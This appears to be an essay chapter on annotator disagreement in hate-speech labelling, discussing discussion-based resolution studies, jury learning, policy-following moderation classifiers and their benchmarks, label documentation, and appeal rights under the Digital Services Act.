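Giving a minority more influence can mean more work for its members. Suppose a group makes up 13 of a forum's 100 annotators, and the forum wants it to supply 42% of the labels, the share that changed the verdict in the ten-person example. Each member would have to label almost five times as many posts as each annotator outside the group, and many of those posts would insult them. Fleisig and colleagues warn that this can be an undue burden, especially if the group doesn't get a better service in return. They suggest methods that learn from fewer labels, and arrangements that leave communities in control of their data. The forum could also give more weight to the labels it already has from the group, but it would then rely heavily on 13 people.

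Some people will object to the project itself. Fleisig and colleagues cite Hoffmann's (2020) argument that including people in a dataset can forestall calls for more radical change. They also cite Stevens and Keyes (2021), who observe that more representative data for facial recognition does not address the underlying problem of surveillance. Similarly, members of a targeted group might want to tell the forum to stop deleting posts automatically and hire more moderators, but annotators who can only click "hateful" or "not hateful" have no way to propose this.

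Consultation therefore has to start early enough to change the question. Fleisig and colleagues favour involving people in defining the problem and evaluating the result, but they admit that institutions reward researchers for collecting data quickly. An organisation can at least publish the main objections and its response to each, so that people can see whether the objections had any effect. A general acknowledgement like the one in OpenAI's release notes doesn't show this.

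### Letting annotators argue

Discussion can show whether two annotators hold different views or one of them missed something. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested this with 316 Mechanical Turk workers in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was to use a written definition to decide whether a sentence expressed a relation between a person and a place, such as the person having lived there.

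Workers first labelled ten texts alone. The researchers then put the workers into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each disputed text in two rounds of anonymous chat, and each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable". Some groups lost a member before they finished. A case counted as resolved only if everyone still in the group chose the same label.

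About half of 136 groups that began split two against one eventually agreed on the majority's original label. The other groups either adopted the dissenter's label or stayed divided. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure discouraged people from simply following the majority. But combining the last two outcomes hides how often a dissenter persuaded the others, which may have been rare.

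Groups were less likely to agree if members attributed their disagreement to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. They were more likely to agree if one person wrote much more than the others. Where the correct answer was known, these groups were also more likely to be right, so the others may have agreed because the most active member had the best argument, not because they gave up.

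The researchers could check accuracy for 25 of the sentences about people and places. Workers who discussed their disagreements labelled these more accurately than before. Workers who only reconsidered their answers, or who only learned that others disagreed, showed no detectable improvement, but those groups had only 24 and 26 people. The comparison left out labels that workers had changed to "irresolvable". If workers chose that option mainly for hard sentences, part of the improvement came from removing those sentences.

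#### Agreement after discussion

Experts may resolve every disagreement they discuss and still leave doubts about the result. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three certified sleep technologists assign a sleep stage to each of 1,920 half-minute recordings. The technologists disagreed on 29% of the recordings and met to discuss 30 of these. They could have declared a case irresolvable but reached a unanimous decision on all 30.

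Their decisions often differed from the majority vote (kappa was 0.54). One technologist's original labels matched the final decisions hardly better than chance (kappa was 0.02), so this person must have changed their mind often. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as displaying the signals at different scales, and discussion is a good way to find those. But the true sleep stage was unknown, so the study can't show that the unanimous labels were more accurate than the majority's. Colleagues who meet in person may also change their labels for reasons other than evidence.

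Discussion seems to resolve less disagreement when the question is about norms. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure that measures whether people are unsure about an item or disagree about it, then provides more context for the uncertain items and a discussion for the disputed ones. Among the 10% of cases with the most uncertainty, disagreement fell by 22.2% when people rated how similar two words were, but by only 11.2% when they rated how toxic comments were.

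Annotators therefore need a way to end a discussion without agreeing. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), annotators reviewed the majority's labels and flagged the ones they disputed for a group discussion. They usually reached consensus, and recorded "No consensus" when they didn't. They used a separate label, "Cannot say", for clips whose toxicity everyone agreed was impossible to determine. A forum could respond to "Cannot say" by looking for more context, such as who was speaking, but for "No consensus" it has to accept several labels or make a rule.

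The main objection to discussion is its cost. In the 2018 experiment, workers earned $1 for completing only the first stage and $6, before further bonuses, for completing all four. Stages started an hour apart, and about a fifth of the workers dropped out before the end. The researchers excluded 110 of the 418 groups, mostly because of inactive members. A large project could hold discussions for a sample of disputed items and turn the conclusions into guidelines for the rest. This would cost less, but the people who discussed the sample would set limits for everyone else, so the project should report who they were.

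### Publishing the labels and the limits

Once the labelling is finished, a project can publish enough for others to reconstruct its limits. Fleisig and colleagues recommend releasing individual labels where possible, and describing how the project selected annotators, how many items each one labelled, and which ones it filtered out. They also want projects to describe the normative limits they imposed and their reasons for discarding any data. The table uses invented details to show what the forum might publish.

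| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Annotators knew that the forum would delete posts labelled "hateful". |
| Limits | Annotators could disagree about severity, but not about which groups the rule protects. |
| Annotators | 100 people, including 30 recruited through two advocacy groups; nobody labelled more than 200 posts |
| Removed annotators | Four, for failing questions with obvious answers; nobody for disagreeing with the majority |
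| Removed posts | 60 that nobody could understand without the rest of the conversation |
| Deciding rule | A post is "hateful" if at least half of its annotators say so. |

With this record and the individual labels, a critic could recalculate the results with a different cut-off or check whether the 30 people from advocacy groups lost most of the close votes. The critic could also argue that the forum should have found the missing conversations instead of removing 60 posts.

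*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise risks, comes closer to this than most datasets. Three people labelled each item, and reviewers settled the unresolved cases, recording their decisions separately so that the annotators' own labels were kept. Of the 251 sampled items, 243 received a final label. The annotators had been unanimous on 165 of these, split two to one on 67 and chosen three different labels for 11. Seven of the eight dropped items came from the part of the test that dealt with types of action. Only 3% of the sample was dropped, but removing items mainly from one category could make that category look clearer than it is.

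Detailed records create a risk to privacy. A reader could probably identify an annotator from their age, religion and home town, and then find out how they judged hundreds of posts about religion. The forum could publish individual labels under random ID numbers and let only approved researchers see the personal details. Critics would then have to rely on those researchers to check whether a group was consistently outvoted.

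### Choosing a jury

The forum can also postpone the choice of whose views count until it uses the classifier. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator in a toxicity dataset would rate a new comment from 0 to 4. A developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men, or four Black jurors. The system draws 100 such juries from the annotators in the dataset, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and returns the median of the 100 averages. In the study, a result of 1 or more counted as toxic.

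The composition can depend on the comment, with more women on the jury for a comment about women, for example. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose jurors from the targeted group would rate a post 2 on average and other jurors 0.4. With three members of the targeted group on the jury, the average is

(3 × 2 + 9 × 0.4) / 12 = 0.8

so the post is not toxic. With four members it is 0.93, and with five it is 1.07. Two seats therefore decide the outcome, and a user whose complaint was rejected could point to them. Under an ordinary classifier, neither the user nor the forum would know this.

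Jury learning's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one rating per comment. The standard classifier's errors were larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). With jury learning, the errors for the two groups were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and colleagues also asked online community moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had, on average, 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors found among the dataset's annotators. Decisions differed from the standard classifier's in an average of 13.6% of cases, mostly on comments that divided people more than usual. Some of these differences may not be due to who was on the jury, because the two systems also differ in how accurately they predict people's ratings.

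The results can look more exact than they are. When the researchers compared predictions for 550 juries of ten with those jurors' real ratings, the average error was 0.27. In the example above, the jury's rating of 0.8 is only 0.2 below the cut-off, so real jurors could easily have reached the opposite verdict. A report that "58% of the jury" consider a comment toxic also sounds like a survey result, when it is a prediction. Small groups are a particular problem, since the dataset contained only 54 Hispanic conservative men.

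An explicit setting can still be a bad one. Gordon and colleagues accept that a developer could choose racist jurors or leave out the people a comment targets, and they worry that a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. They therefore want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and a tool that lets anyone try a different composition. They compare the resulting debate to a Batson challenge, in which a party to a US trial objects that the other side has removed a juror for a forbidden reason. But publishing the composition only helps if someone has to answer objections.

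### Classifiers that apply a written policy

Jury learning changes who decides but leaves the meaning of "toxic" to the jurors. Other classifiers take a written policy with each post, instead of inferring one from labelled examples as conventional classifiers do, so a forum can change the limit by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. Both return their reasoning with each decision.

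If the forum wants to permit reclaimed slurs, it can add an exception and apply the new text to old posts the same day, without relabelling its data or retraining anything. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI also published teen safety policies in this form for developers to adapt. Anyone who thinks one of these policies is too strict can quote the sentence they object to.

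CoPE, a smaller model, also accepts any policy but answers only 0 or 1. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) report that it was at least as accurate as leading models in seven areas of harm, despite being about 1% of their size. A small model is cheaper to run on every post, but a 0 or 1 is little help to a user who asks why their post was removed.

Testing these models is difficult because the correct label depends on the policy. According to *CoPE* (2025), most public test sets don't disclose the instructions their annotators received, and some policies are as vague as "label hate speech". The researchers therefore had to build their own tests. Missing documentation for old datasets makes it harder to check the tools that could replace them.

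#### How well models follow a policy

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a demanding test with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies. The first policy contains about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a permitted act a violation. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. A model's answer is correct only if it lists every violated rule and no others.

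| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions added | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

A typical case has five to seven violated rules, so a model can fail while getting most of them right. Other language models produced the answer key by majority vote, and experts agreed with a little over 90% of the answers they checked in a sample. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the figures probably no longer reflect the best systems.

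The fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is still a serious warning, because rules about speech rely heavily on exceptions. For example, some rules exempt reclaimed slurs, and Facebook's allowed users to discuss the prison conditions of designated people. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match it, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. They also confused mentioning a claim with endorsing it, which would lead them to label a post against sexism as sexist. Judging one rule at a time, with its exceptions already attached, solved much of the problem for the smaller model, but it requires many more runs per post and someone has to organise the policy first.

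Under a policy such as "Remove hateful posts", the model's training still determines which posts count as hateful. The same is true of undefined words in Constitutional AI's principles. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind its public models, by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. The experts' interpretation may therefore determine what undefined words mean in somebody else's policy.

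OpenAI found that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some product launches, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which content Safety Reasoner examines. If a forum did the same, any hateful post that the first classifier missed would stay online, even if it broke the written policy. The forum should test the classifier and the reasoning model together and publish the combined result.

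### Reasons and appeals

A written limit helps users only if the forum tells them which rule it applied. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a service that removes a post to give the user a specific explanation, including the rule it relied on and whether software made the decision. Larger platforms also have to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and can't let software alone decide them. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the platform.

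These rights are less useful if the rule is vague. A forum whose only rule is "no hateful content" can cite it in every explanation without telling the user anything new. The person who reviews the appeal has no further guidance, so they are in effect an eleventh annotator who can overrule the other ten.

The success rate of appeals doesn't show how often a classifier is wrong. Suppose a forum's classifier deletes 10,000 posts, users appeal 200 of the deletions, and the forum restores 100 posts. Half of the appeals succeeded, but the forum has admitted mistakes in only 1% of the deletions. Nobody knows how many of the 9,800 unappealed deletions were wrong, because users may have missed the notice, expected to lose or not cared enough to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of those deletions would give a much better estimate of how many were mistakes.

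An appeal may also restore one post without changing the limit. To correct the limit, the forum has to look for the same mistake in other posts. Facebook could not determine how many other posts it had wrongly removed while its exception for prisoners was missing. A forum that stores its deleted posts and the rule applied to each could add the missing exception and rerun the classifier on all of them.

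Published rules also help people who want to get around them. Users who know that a forum deletes a listed slur can misspell it, or pretend to belong to the targeted group if they know that reclaimed slurs are exempt. But secrecy gives limited protection, since Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services missed hate speech that avoided slurs and names of groups. A forum can publish its definition, exceptions and reasons while keeping its list of misspellings private. Independent auditors could inspect the private list, because a harmless word on it would cause wrongful deletions that users couldn't explain from the published rules.
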